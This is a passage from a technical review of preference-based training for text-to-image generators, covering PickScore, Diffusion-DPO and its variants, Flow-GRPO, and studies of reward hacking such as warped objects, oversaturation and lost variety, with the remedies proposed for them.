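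ImageReward, trained on 136,892 pairs, scored 61.1%. CLIP-H, which was not trained on preference labels, scored 60.8%, a difference of only one or two pairs out of 500. The original Human Preference Score reached 66.7% after training on only about 20,000 choices. Those choices, like Pick-a-Pic's, were made by the people who wrote the prompts.

That pattern suggests that people who write prompts and hired raters want different things, but the scoring models also differed in other ways. ImageReward, for instance, was built on a different network, so CLIP-H doesn't show how ImageReward would have performed without training on its labels. Kirstain and colleagues listed the networks, training settings, amount of data and kinds of images as possible explanations, but didn't settle the question. Ma and colleagues have since trained one architecture separately on each of three sets of labels, which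 removes the network as a possible explanation.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy on ImageReward pairs | Accuracy on Pick-a-Pic pairs | Accuracy on HPS v2 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (hired raters) | 65.5% | 64.4% | 80.5% |
| HPS v2 (hired raters) | 62.6% | 64.4% | 82.3% |
| Pick-a-Pic (prompt authors) | 61.0% | 70.6% | 80.2% |

Training on the prompt writers' own choices instead of either set of raters' labels adds about six points on Pick-a-Pic. The amount of data can't explain the gain, since HPS v2 has more comparisons than Pick-a-Pic, yet models trained on it do no better on Pick-a-Pic than those trained on ImageReward's much smaller dataset. But a model trained on the prompt writers' choices scores 4.5 points lower on ImageReward's pairs than one trained on ImageReward's own labels. Each dataset has its own prompts, generators and instructions, and a model does best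 on the kind of data it was trained on. Some of the six points probably reflect the prompt writers' knowledge of what they wanted, and the rest would have appeared even if Kirstain and colleagues had hired strangers to use the app.

### How well the score works in practice

The main argument for PickScore is its practical usefulness, for example in ranking generators. The team ran three generators at three guidance scales each. The guidance scale controls how strongly a generator exaggerates the prompt's influence. Human judges ranked the nine resulting images for each of 100 captions from COCO. The generators' win rates under PickScore had a correlation of 0.917 with their win rates among the judges. For FID, the correlation was −0.900. The team's explanation is that people like the vivid images that a high guidance scale produces, while FID penalises those images for looking unlike ordinary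 photographs.

Nine settings make a small test, and a score that simply rewarded vividness might also have done well on it. A broader test used about 14,000 real users' choices among images from 45 combinations of generator and setting. The team converted the choices into Elo ratings, which rank competitors by the results of many pairwise contests, and did the same with each automatic score's predictions. PickScore's ratings correlated at 0.79 with the users', compared with 0.67 for the first Human Preference Score, 0.49 for ImageReward and 0.31 for CLIP-H. PickScore had an advantage because its training data came from the same app as these users. In Ma and colleagues' ranking of mostly newer generators, PickScore's correlation was 0.81, slightly above ImageReward's but below the 0.87 of HPS v2, which was trained on hired raters' judgments.

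PickScore also helps to choose among images. For each of 100 prompts, the team generated 100 candidates by combining five random starting points with 20 prompt templates, some of which added phrases such as "award-winning". Judges preferred PickScore's top image to CLIP-H's in 71.3% of comparisons and to the aesthetic predictor's in 85.1%. They preferred it to a random image from the plain prompt in 71.4% and to a random image from any template in 82.0%, so the added phrases seem to have made the average image worse. Because the judges were again outsiders, the experiment shows that a score trained on prompt authors' choices can be used to pick images that other people like, but doesn't test whether the prompt authors would have liked them.

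Kirstain and colleagues also report that PickScore often selects a more attractive image than CLIP-H does, "at times, at the cost of faithfulness to the prompt". Wu and colleagues noticed the same tendency in their own score. Yet 90.5% of PickScore's top images matched the text better, by CLIP-H's measure, than the aesthetic predictor's top images did, so PickScore doesn't select for beauty alone. The model seems to have learned this compromise from the users. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* describes people in the Pick-a-Pic data favouring photorealistic images even when these missed some of the style requested in the prompt.

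Someone generating mad pandas for fun may be quite happy to give up a detail of their prompt for a better picture. That compromise works less well for other requests, such as the dataset's prompt for a product photo of sneakers. A shop that needed such a photo couldn't use a beautiful picture of the wrong shoe. PickScore applies preferences learned from people playing with prompts to requests like the shop's, and a generator trained directly on the same choices may do so too.

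### What the author's own choice leaves out

Another prompt in the dataset asks for a giant ice cream cone that melts and creates a river through a city. Suppose the app returns one image of a cone on an empty street and another of a river with no cone. The user picks the cone because it is closer to the prompt, and the label doesn't show that both images failed. A tie wouldn't show this either, because users can call a tie when both images are perfect or when both are useless, and the loss treats the two cases identically. A thumbs-down from a chatbot user at least records that an answer was bad.

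The data page for *Pick a Pic* also lists a separate file of images that users downloaded. A download suggests that the user thought an image was worth keeping, not just better than one alternative, though many users must have enjoyed images without saving them. PickScore was trained only on the comparisons.

Users can also change their minds while they choose. The person who wanted a flood of ice cream may see a pink cone against a sunset, like it, and spend the next ten comparisons looking for better sunsets. The prompt stays the same, so training treats the early and late choices as evidence about one request. The late choices may well better reflect what this user now wants, but they poorly predict what other people who type the same prompt will want. If the user instead adds "at sunset" to the prompt, the app starts again with new images, and the comparisons don't show whether the user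 was correcting a failure or following a new idea.

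## Diffusion-DPO: training a generator directly on the choices

With ImageReward and PickScore, a generator learns from people's choices indirectly, through a scoring model. According to the textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), training against such a score requires newly generated outputs for every update and several large models running at once, and the generator can exploit flaws in the score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids this by training directly on the labelled pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and Wallace, Dang and colleagues then adapted it to image generators as Diffusion-DPO.

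### Removing the score from the equations

Write p(x) for the probability that the generator makes output x for a given prompt, and p₀(x) for the same probability under the starting model, which stays frozen as a reference. RLHF looks for the generator that maximises

average of s(x) − β log(p(x)/p₀(x))

where s is the score, the average runs over the generator's own outputs, and the average of the logarithm is the KL divergence. To see why the best solution has the form given earlier, define a new distribution,

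p\*(x) = p₀(x) × e^(s(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p₀(x) × e^(s(x)/β) over every possible output, so that the probabilities add up to 1. With a little algebra, the quantity to maximise becomes

β log Z − β × KL(p, p\*)

Z doesn't depend on p, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best generator is p\*.

This solution is hard to use directly, because nobody can add up Z over every possible text or image. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the equation for the score:

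s(x) = β log(p\*(x)/p₀(x)) + β log Z

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. Putting the generator being trained in place of p\* gives a loss that contains no scores at all:

loss = −log sigmoid(β log(p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)) − β log(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)))

RLHF converts a gap between two images' scores into odds, and DPO uses the same relation in reverse, converting the generator's odds into a score gap. Suppose β is 1 and the generator starts out equally likely to make either of two images. If it becomes 2.2 times as likely to make the first as the second, the implied score gap is 0.8. Training adjusts the odds until the implied gaps fit the labels.

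Each update raises the probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that their language model could degenerate without this weighting.

Because DPO has the same ideal solution as RLHF, it also keeps the Bradley-Terry model's assumption of one shared scale. In practice, DPO differs from RLHF because it uses a fixed set of pairs, so nobody judges the pictures the generator makes during training.

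### From probabilities to denoising errors

A language model can supply the probabilities that the loss needs because it assigns a probability to each piece of an answer it generates. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. A diffusion model can reach the same picture through countless sequences of partly denoised images, and the picture's probability is the total over all of them. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) explains that this total is intractable to compute.

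Wallace and colleagues therefore compared whole denoising paths. They couldn't list every path that ends in a given picture either, so they approximated the paths by adding noise to the picture. The resulting loss applies −log sigmoid to an average over paths. Because the −log sigmoid curve bends upwards, its value at an average is never higher than the average of its values (Jensen's inequality). Moving the average outside the curve therefore gives an upper bound on the loss, as Liu and colleagues describe, and a program can lower this bound using one randomly chosen denoising step at a time.

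At a single step, the model's prediction is a bell curve around its best guess, so the logarithm of the probability depends on a squared error. The probabilities in the DPO loss turn into the same noise-prediction errors that ordinary diffusion training uses:

loss = −log sigmoid(−k × [(E(chosen) − E₀(chosen)) − (E(rejected) − E₀(rejected))])

E is the squared error of the model being trained, E₀ is the squared error of its frozen copy, and k combines β with a weight for the noise level. The loss falls when the model becomes better than the frozen copy at denoising the chosen image and worse at denoising the rejected one.

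Suppose the frozen copy has an error of 0.30 on the chosen image and 0.32 on the rejected one, while the model has errors of 0.27 and 0.34. The model's error is 0.03 lower than the copy's on the chosen image and 0.02 higher on the rejected one, so the expression in square brackets is −0.05. With k at 20, the loss is −log sigmoid(1), or 0.31. At the start of training, when the model and its copy were identical, the loss was 0.69.

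Making a diffusion model worse at denoising rejected images can improve it, because the model generates images by following its own noise predictions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that larger errors near rejected images redirect the denoising path away from them.

### What the training improves

Wallace and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL on the second version of Pick-a-Pic. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *When Preferences Diverge* that it contains 959,000 comparisons. About one in nine is a tie and was not used in training.

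*Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the trained models with the originals on the HPS v2 test prompts, using five automatic measures.

| Measure | Stable Diffusion 1.5: prompts on which the trained model scores higher | SDXL: original | SDXL: trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 76.4% | 0.2290 | 0.2288 |
| HPS v2 | 69.5% | 0.2900 | 0.2927 |
| ImageReward | 63.5% | 0.905 | 1.016 |
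| Aesthetic predictor | 66.9% | 6.127 | 6.138 |
| CLIP score | 57.5% | 0.3847 | 0.3840 |

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the training seems to have improved the pictures' look (measured by the aesthetic predictor) more than their match with the prompt (measured by CLIP score). The difference may be partly an artefact, because every method in this comparison won between 53% and 59% of prompts by CLIP score, including those that did much better on the other measures. CLIP score may be too insensitive to detect most of the improvement. The 76.4% win rate by PickScore is also less impressive than it looks, because PickScore was trained on choices by the same app's users. It shows that the generator learned those users' preferences, which was the aim of the training.

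Preference training hardly changed SDXL's aesthetic score but clearly raised its score on ImageReward, whose raters had to check the match with the text. This doesn't fit the idea that such training mainly makes pictures prettier. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) reports the same contrast on Pick-a-Pic prompts, where the aesthetic score stayed at 5.99 and ImageReward rose from 0.51 to 0.76. The two papers' CLIP results differ, however, with *Divergence Minimization* reporting a rise from 0.3775 to 0.3890 on the HPS v2 prompts and Fu and colleagues finding no gain. So it remains unclear how much better SDXL became at following prompts.

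A generator can also improve by training on only the chosen images. Zhang and colleagues tried this on both models and measured ImageReward scores on Pick-a-Pic validation prompts.

| Generator | Original | Copying the chosen images | Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −0.15 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| SDXL | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

For the older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, copying scored higher than Diffusion-DPO. Pick-a-Pic's images came largely from newer models, so the generator could improve by copying almost any of them, whether or not a user had preferred it. The scores somewhat overstate the quality of the copying method's images, which Zhang and colleagues found to be low when they looked at them. SDXL had much less to gain from copying. Comparison with the rejected image made a large difference for SDXL, and this is the better evidence that pairwise labels carry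 information a generator can use.

### When both images become less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between the change in the model's error on the chosen image and the change in its error on the rejected image. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the error on the chosen image instead rises from 0.30 to 0.33 and the error on the rejected image rises from 0.32 to 0.40. The expression in brackets is still 0.03 − 0.08 = −0.05, so the loss is still 0.31, even though the model has become worse at denoising both images, including the one the user liked.

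When Fu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO, the gap between the model's denoising errors on chosen and rejected images widened as intended, but both errors tended to rise. With longer training, PickScore and HPS v2 scores rose at first, then levelled off or fell, and the generated images developed oversaturated colours and texture artefacts.

The loss itself is part of the reason. *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences Through f-Divergence Minimization*, by Sun, Xia and colleagues, compares how strongly the loss pushes on each image's probability, measured relative to the starting model. If the chosen image is now 1.2 times as likely as at the start and the rejected one 0.6 times, the loss pushes twice as strongly on the rejected image (1.2/0.6). The imbalance grows as training succeeds, so lowering the rejected image's probability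 becomes the easier way to reduce the loss.

That explains why the rejected image's probability falls fast, but not why the chosen image's falls with it. This is probably because the two images resemble each other. Both answer the same prompt and come from the same network weights, so a change that makes the model worse at denoising one can easily make it worse at denoising the other. The probabilities of chosen and rejected answers also fall together in language models trained with DPO. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews the proposed causes, which include limited model capacity and the effects of earlier training, and cites a study in which pairs of similar answers seemed to contribute most.

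Fu and colleagues' remedy acts on this link. Let g(chosen) and g(rejected) be the directions in which each image's error rises fastest. If they point roughly the same way, raising the error on the rejected image raises it on the chosen one too. The program therefore multiplies the rejected image's contribution by

λ = (1 − μ) × ‖g(chosen)‖² / (g(chosen) · g(rejected))

and keeps λ between 0 and 1. The setting μ is a safety margin. If the top of the fraction is 1 and the bottom is 2, a full-strength update would make the chosen image's error worse, and halving the rejected image's contribution is just enough to prevent that. When the two directions don't conflict, the program leaves the contribution alone. The guarantee holds only for small updates, and the program estimates the directions from the network's outputs because using all its weights would take about 70% longer.

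On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the safeguard raised ImageReward from 0.17 to 0.62 on the HPS v2 prompts, and its pictures beat those from plain Diffusion-DPO in 68% of comparisons, averaged over the five measures. On SDXL, ImageReward rose only slightly, from 1.016 to 1.033.

The American company Krea ran into this problem while building its 2026 image generator. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues write that across different mixtures of preference data, the model widened the gap by making both images less likely, "but at different rates". They add that this would be desirable if both images were worse than what the model already produces. That must be true of many Pick-a-Pic pairs by now. For example, a good generator should become less likely to produce either of the failed ice cream images, but DPO treats that pair just like a choice between two excellent ones.

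In Krea's case, the fall also pulled the model away from the range of images it had learned in its initial training, and fine-grained artefacts appeared late in the process. The team's modified method, STPO, adds a term to the loss and changes the original DPO formula to reduce this drift. Lee and colleagues give no formula for STPO and don't compare it with plain DPO, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

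Wang and colleagues trace the artefacts to the squared error. Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel patterns. Some changes to a picture, such as giving a face a different expression, keep it within that part, while others make it stop looking like a natural image. The squared error treats both kinds of change alike. The team's alternative penalises the second kind more heavily, and it beat Diffusion-DPO in 63% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaged over four automatic measures. It also kept the pictures for each prompt more varied, and the difference grew during training. Variety matters because if a generator makes only one kind of city for the prompt "city scene", either Arthur or Beth won't get a picture they would choose.

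How much the joint fall harms users probably depends on the request. In language models it tends to hurt performance on mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are correct. Thousands of pictures would satisfy a request for a dragon at sunset, so losing some of the good ones may do little damage. A request for exactly four red apples in a circle is closer to a mathematics problem because far fewer pictures would be correct, so the fall may do more harm there.

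### Mistakes, minority tastes and ties

Diffusion-DPO treats every label as correct. To measure the effect of wrong labels, Zhang and colleagues reversed a random share of the Pick-a-Pic choices before training Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model's ImageReward score was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.05 with 10% reversed, 0.00 with 20% and −0.05 with 30%. It scored −0.15 before this training, so reversing 20% of the labels removed about half of the gain. That is slightly more than the 40% loss that simple arithmetic predicts, since each reversed label also cancels a correct one.

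Real disagreement is less random. Zhang and colleagues showed 25 people a pair of images made for a prompt about a human girl who used to be a cat, and 18 preferred the one that the Pick-a-Pic user had rejected. They call such labels minority samples, a category that also includes mistakes. Their method, Adaptive-DPO, finds these labels during training and gives them less weight. It keeps several averaged copies of the model from earlier in training. For each pair, it measures how far the copies' implied preferences contradict the label and how much they vary among themselves, then multiplies the two to get a value u. It weights the pair by 1/(1 + k₁u), where k₁ is a constant, and also requires pairs with a low u to reach a wider gap.

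With 20% of the labels reversed, this raised the ImageReward score from 0.00 to 0.34. With the original labels, it scored 0.43, compared with 0.16 for Diffusion-DPO, and on SDXL it scored 0.95, compared with 0.87. A simpler approach, which replaces each label with the majority vote of the original label and four automatic scores, scored 0.32 on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

These gains are easy to misread because ImageReward and the other measures in the study mostly reflect the taste of an average judge, so a method that discounts unusual choices should do well on them almost by construction. In Pick-a-Pic, the person who made the unusual choice also wrote the prompt, while the 18 people who disagreed about the cat girl didn't know what the picture was for. The user may have clicked carelessly, or may have rejected a prettier image because it missed the idea. Adaptive-DPO can't distinguish these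 cases, and in the second it discards the information that makes a prompt author's label more valuable than a stranger's.

Ties raise a similar problem. Diffusion-DPO drops them, although two images can tie because each is better in a different way. *EditReward* (2025), which describes a scoring model for image editing, uses such pairs. If one image follows the instruction better and the other looks better, the pair goes into the training data twice, with opposite labels. If the model gives each image a single overall score, the combined loss on the two entries is lowest when the scores are equal, much as in PickScore's treatment of ties. The reason for the tie is therefore lost again unless the model scores the two qualities separately.

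### Captions in place of choices

Part of what Diffusion-DPO achieves may not require human choices. In *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues (2025) pair an image's own caption with a version in which a language model has changed a detail, such as "inside" to "outside" or three trees to five. The loss has the same form as in Diffusion-DPO, but it trains the generator to denoise the image better when given the right caption and worse when given the wrong one. Such pairs take almost no effort to make, and the preferred caption is simply the one that describes the image correctly.

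The team first trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to imitate a million captioned images and then applied the caption comparisons. On the HPS v2 prompts, the imitation stage alone beat the original model on 76% of prompts by ImageReward and 52% by CLIP score. The caption comparisons raised these figures to 82% and 56%. Most of the improvement in ImageReward wins therefore came from imitating good images, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the same generator. The team also had a familiar problem with picture quality, which declined after a number of training steps. Capping the error on the wrong caption stopped the decline.

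In a second experiment, Cheng Xian and colleagues trained a model on only the chosen images from Pick-a-Pic and compared it with Diffusion-DPO trained on the full pairs. The figures are the share of Pick-a-Pic test prompts on which each method beat the original Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Measure | Caption comparisons | Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| HPS v2 | 75.8% | 70.2% |
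| ImageReward | 75.8% | 63.6% |
| PickScore | 70.6% | 71.6% |

This method still used images that users had selected, but without the ones they rejected, and it beat Diffusion-DPO on three of the four measures. Diffusion-DPO kept a narrow lead only on PickScore, the measure closest to the taste of the people who made the choices. Training with mismatched captions can teach a generator the difference between three trees and five, but not which of two correct pictures someone would prefer.

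## Flow-GRPO and reward hacking: training hard against a learned score

Diffusion-DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead scores new pictures from the current generator in every round of training. This improves the generator quickly, but also steers it towards any picture that scores higher than it should. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises but the pictures get no better, or get worse. Language models trained on human approval have the same problem.

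### Why a flow model needs added noise

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and many other recent generators are flow-matching models, close relatives of diffusion models. Their training also mixes images with noise,

mixture = (1 − t) × image + t × noise

but the network learns to predict noise − image, the direction from the picture to the noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise at t = 1 and takes small steps the other way until t = 0. These steps involve no chance, so the starting noise fixes the picture.

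Reinforcement learning needs randomness in the sampler for two reasons. It learns by trying alternatives, but a deterministic sampler follows only one path from each starting noise. It also uses the probability of each step, which takes a lot of computation to find for such a sampler. Liu, Liu and colleagues therefore add fresh noise at every step and correct the direction to compensate. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) explains that the partly denoised images then keep the distribution they had in the original model. Each step becomes a draw from a bell curve, so its probability is easy to calculate. The reward rose slowly when too little noise was added, while too much ruined the images and left them with no reward.

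### From scores to updates

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimization, a method first used on language models. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the general loop. With the original Flow-GRPO settings, it runs as follows:

1. The program generates a group of 24 images for one prompt.
2. The reward scores each finished image.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean score from each image's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the image's advantage.
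4. It adjusts the weights to make the denoising steps behind images with a positive advantage more probable, and those behind images with a negative advantage less probable. Every step of an image gets the same advantage, as *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out.
5. It limits how much a single update can gain by changing a step's probability, and subtracts a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

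Suppose four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.37, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training makes the fourth image more likely and the first two less likely, and the third has no effect.

Now suppose the scores are 0.596, 0.598, 0.600 and 0.606. The advantages are exactly the same, so training pushes equally hard in both groups. Yet under the Bradley-Terry model, people would choose the best image over the worst 73% of the time in the first group and 50.2% of the time in the second. Once a generator's images for a prompt are very similar, much of that push may come from errors in the score.

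The training images don't have to be good, because only comparisons within the group count. Liu, Liu and colleagues used 10 denoising steps instead of the usual 40. The images had blurred details and shifted colours, but training ran more than four times as fast and reached the same reward.

Flow-GRPO needs only the reward's score, whereas ReFL also needed its gradient, so the reward can come from an ordinary object detector. One of the rewards was GenEval, a test in which a detector checks whether an image has the right objects, counts, colours and positions. Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95%. Some of the gain carried over to harder prompts. After training on prompts for two to four objects, the model's accuracy on prompts for five or six rose from 13% to 48%.

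With PickScore as the reward, Flow-GRPO also beat several versions of DPO, including one that built its pairs from the generator's own new images. The next table compares training with and without the KL penalty. The last three columns show results on a separate, varied set of prompts, and DeQA measures visible distortion.

| Reward | KL penalty | Result on the reward | Aesthetic predictor | DeQA | ImageReward |
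|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Legible text | no | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Legible text | yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

Without the penalty, training on the GenEval and text rewards lowered image quality. Training on PickScore, also without it, raised all three quality measures, but the pictures converged on a single style. Different starting noise gave nearly identical results, so Arthur and Beth would both get nearly the same city. A measure that scores one image at a time cannot detect this loss of variety.

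### What Hong and colleagues found

In January 2026, Hong, Kao and colleagues published *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, which they describe as the first systematic analysis of the problem. They trained two sizes of Janus-Pro, which builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. The study is therefore about reinforcement learning for image generators in general rather than flow models specifically.

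The team compared four rewards: HPS v2, the preference score trained on hired raters' choices; Grounding DINO, an object detector; ORM, a multimodal language model tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and a combination of HPS v2 and Grounding DINO. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, but the measurements for the HPS v2 run began to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

Hong and colleagues checked for hacking by tracking scores not used in training and by looking at the pictures. Each reward mainly improved the measures closest to it. Training on HPS v2 raised the aesthetic score but lowered the match with the prompt, while training on Grounding DINO or ORM did roughly the reverse. PickScore showed no consistent rise under any reward, even HPS v2. Since HPS v2 and PickScore are both based on human choices, some of the gain on HPS v2 was probably specific to that model, though the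 different kind of judge who labeled PickScore's data may also explain the result.

The pictures differed in the same way. Training on HPS v2 produced striking, oversaturated colours and vibrant backgrounds, with less accurate objects. Training on Grounding DINO and ORM produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism. The combined reward still produced unrealistic, saturated images. Under every reward, the team found structural defects such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

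Hong and colleagues then tested whether existing scores could detect such defects. They assembled 202 pairs, each with one clean and one defective image for the same prompt, and counted a tie as half a correct answer. Accuracy was 53% for HPS v2, 51% for DeQA and 42% for the aesthetic predictor. Grounding DINO and ORM gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs. ImageReward was the most accurate of the eight existing scores, at 68%, perhaps because its raters had to mark defects such as malformed bodies.

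The team's remedy, ArtifactReward, asks a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and computes

score = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

from the probabilities of the two answers. The model itself needs no retraining. A program collects images on which it answered wrongly, has a language model diagnose the errors and rewrite the question, and keeps the versions that work best. About 200 labelled images were enough. ArtifactReward got 80% on the pairs, although this comparison may favour it because the team had tuned the question on similar examples.

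Adding it to the training reward made pictures more realistic in every setting. The figures below come from WISE, a benchmark that uses GPT-4o to judge the images.

| Janus-Pro size | Training reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | none | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| 1B | HPS v2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| 1B | HPS v2 + ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
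| 7B | none | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| 7B | HPS v2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| 7B | HPS v2 + ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

The smaller model improved on all three measures when trained on HPS v2 alone, despite the hacking. The larger model's images became prettier but less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt. A flawed score can apparently still improve a weak generator considerably, but does more harm to one that already makes decent pictures. ArtifactReward more than reversed the loss of realism but made the images somewhat less attractive. But GPT-4o is a learned judge too, and the benchmark doesn't show whether people would agree with its judgments.

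### Wrong about raters, or right about the wrong people

An over-optimised picture can disappoint a user in two ways. The score may be high for a picture that raters would reject, or it may correctly predict that raters will like a picture when the user wanted something else. Better labels from the same raters can fix only the first problem. If raters and the user want different things, optimising for a more accurate score moves the generator further from what the user wants.

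The warped rackets and merged bodies are the clearest case of a score mispredicting raters' judgments. People can see the defects, but HPS v2 did little better than chance at detecting them. A better reward model should help, and ArtifactReward did. The user's intent can still matter, because someone may have asked for a man with a bear's head. The published version of ArtifactReward's question tells the model to ignore deliberate surreal elements, but doesn't include the user's prompt.

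Oversaturated colour probably involves both failures. Kirstain and colleagues thought that people like vivid images, so a rater may well choose the more colourful of two similar pictures. A user who wanted a grey November street already gets a worse picture, even though the score predicts raters' choices correctly. As training continues, the colours become stronger than in most of the pictures that raters compared. Raters would probably object to these pictures too, so collecting labels on them would improve the score.

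Inserted people are harder to classify. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 800,000 human comparisons and used it with a faster version of Flow-GRPO. Late in training, the generator sometimes added people to scenes whose prompts hadn't asked for any. The team had noticed that the reward model tended to score images with people higher. One of the paper's test prompts, for example, asks for a black square building on a purple hill. If raters prefer the hill with somebody on it, a more accurate reward model would make the generator add people more reliably. But if the training images with people just happened to be better made, the reward model has learned an accidental correlation that better data could remove. Showing raters the same scene with and without the figure would help distinguish between these explanations.

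The same generator drifted towards anime and illustration when the prompt didn't call for a realistic or photographic picture. A user who assumed the picture would be a photograph would have reason to object, but raters who like illustrations would not, because these prompts left the style open.

Even a perfectly accurate score can cause this drift, because training with a weak KL penalty magnifies the majority's preference. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the illustration and 40% the photograph. If the penalty's weight β is 0.1, a generator that started out making equal numbers of each will end up making about 58 illustrations for every photograph.

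*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) describes recurring styles, colours and templates that could arise in the same way. Mistakes in the score may affect which templates recur, but correcting those mistakes would not restore the variety.

Liang and colleagues also trained generators on GenEval alone. The requested objects appeared, but the backgrounds were often simplified or missing. GenEval's object detector isn't meant to predict raters' choices, so it is a poor guide to whether they would like the whole picture. Most raters would presumably want some scenery, and adding HPS v2 to the reward restored it. For the furniture catalogue, though, the user might have needed a plain background.

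### Penalties for leaving the original model

Two studies disagree about how much the KL penalty helps. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, Liu, Liu and colleagues found that training with the penalty took longer but reached the same GenEval accuracy with far less distortion. They conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to stopping early, although they concede that hacking still occurs for some prompts. Liang and colleagues found that the penalty mainly slowed training. When runs with and without it reached similar rewards, the images showed similar hacking.

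The two teams' starting points may explain part of the difference. Liang and colleagues trained and tested without guidance, which is normally used to strengthen the prompt's influence, and their Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium began at 20% on GenEval, compared with 63% for the other team. Their model had to change much more to reach a high reward, so a penalty strong enough to preserve the pictures might also have prevented the improvement. The teams also used different training methods, and Liang and colleagues base their conclusion on how the images looked.

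In Flow-GRPO, the penalty at each step is proportional to the squared difference between the new and the original model's predictions. A change that adds a fourth giraffe the prompt asked for is therefore penalized as much as an equally large change that gives a giraffe a fifth leg. But the penalty preserves some of the original model's variety, which helps users whose taste differs from the raters', even if the score is accurate.

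### Several rewards at once

Combining rewards works when one score penalises flaws that another does not. Adding HPS v2 to the reward restored the backgrounds that training on GenEval had removed, but Liang and colleagues still saw shortcuts dominate after enough training. Hong and colleagues combined HPS v2 with Grounding DINO, but their images still had the saturated colours and structural defects, which neither score reliably detects.

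Adding scores can also make results worse. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on four scores. The most accurate at predicting human choices was a preference score called HP, at 88%. Two of the others were much less accurate, including CLIP score, the lowest at 60%. The team counted how often the trained model's image beat the original model's on all four scores. This happened for 13.7% of images after training on HP alone, and for 12.4% to 13.4% after training on a weighted sum of all four scores, depending on which of four weightings the team used.

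Ba and colleagues also argue that the best attainable score differs between prompts, so a single high target pushes some images past the point where a higher score reflects real improvement. Before training, their method generates 50 images per prompt and uses the best combinations of scores among them as targets. GPT-4o checks new images for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, the program drops the responsible score and returns to an earlier version of the generator. In a test on 200 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human experts 90.5% of the time.

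The method raised the share of images that improved on all four scores to 17.1%. Ten annotators preferred its images to the original model's in 76% of comparisons, to those from one of the weighted sums in 80%, and to those from HP alone in 61%. This is good evidence that raters prefer the results of better scoring. However, the prompts came from DiffusionDB, so the annotators were again judging images made for other people's prompts.

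### Stopping when a held-out score falls

Liu, Yang and colleagues used PickScore only as a check, not for training. At first it rose with the training reward, but later it levelled off or fell. Stopping at that point limits the damage, and Liang and colleagues consider early stopping necessary even with several rewards. Ba and colleagues object that early stopping leaves the cause of the hacking in place. It also gives up any real improvement that further training might bring.

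Checking against a held-out score works only if that score can detect what is going wrong. When Liu, Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a penalty, ImageReward and aesthetic predictor scores rose while variety collapsed. HPS v2 and DeQA would be poor at detecting warped rackets, given their results on Hong and colleagues' pairs.

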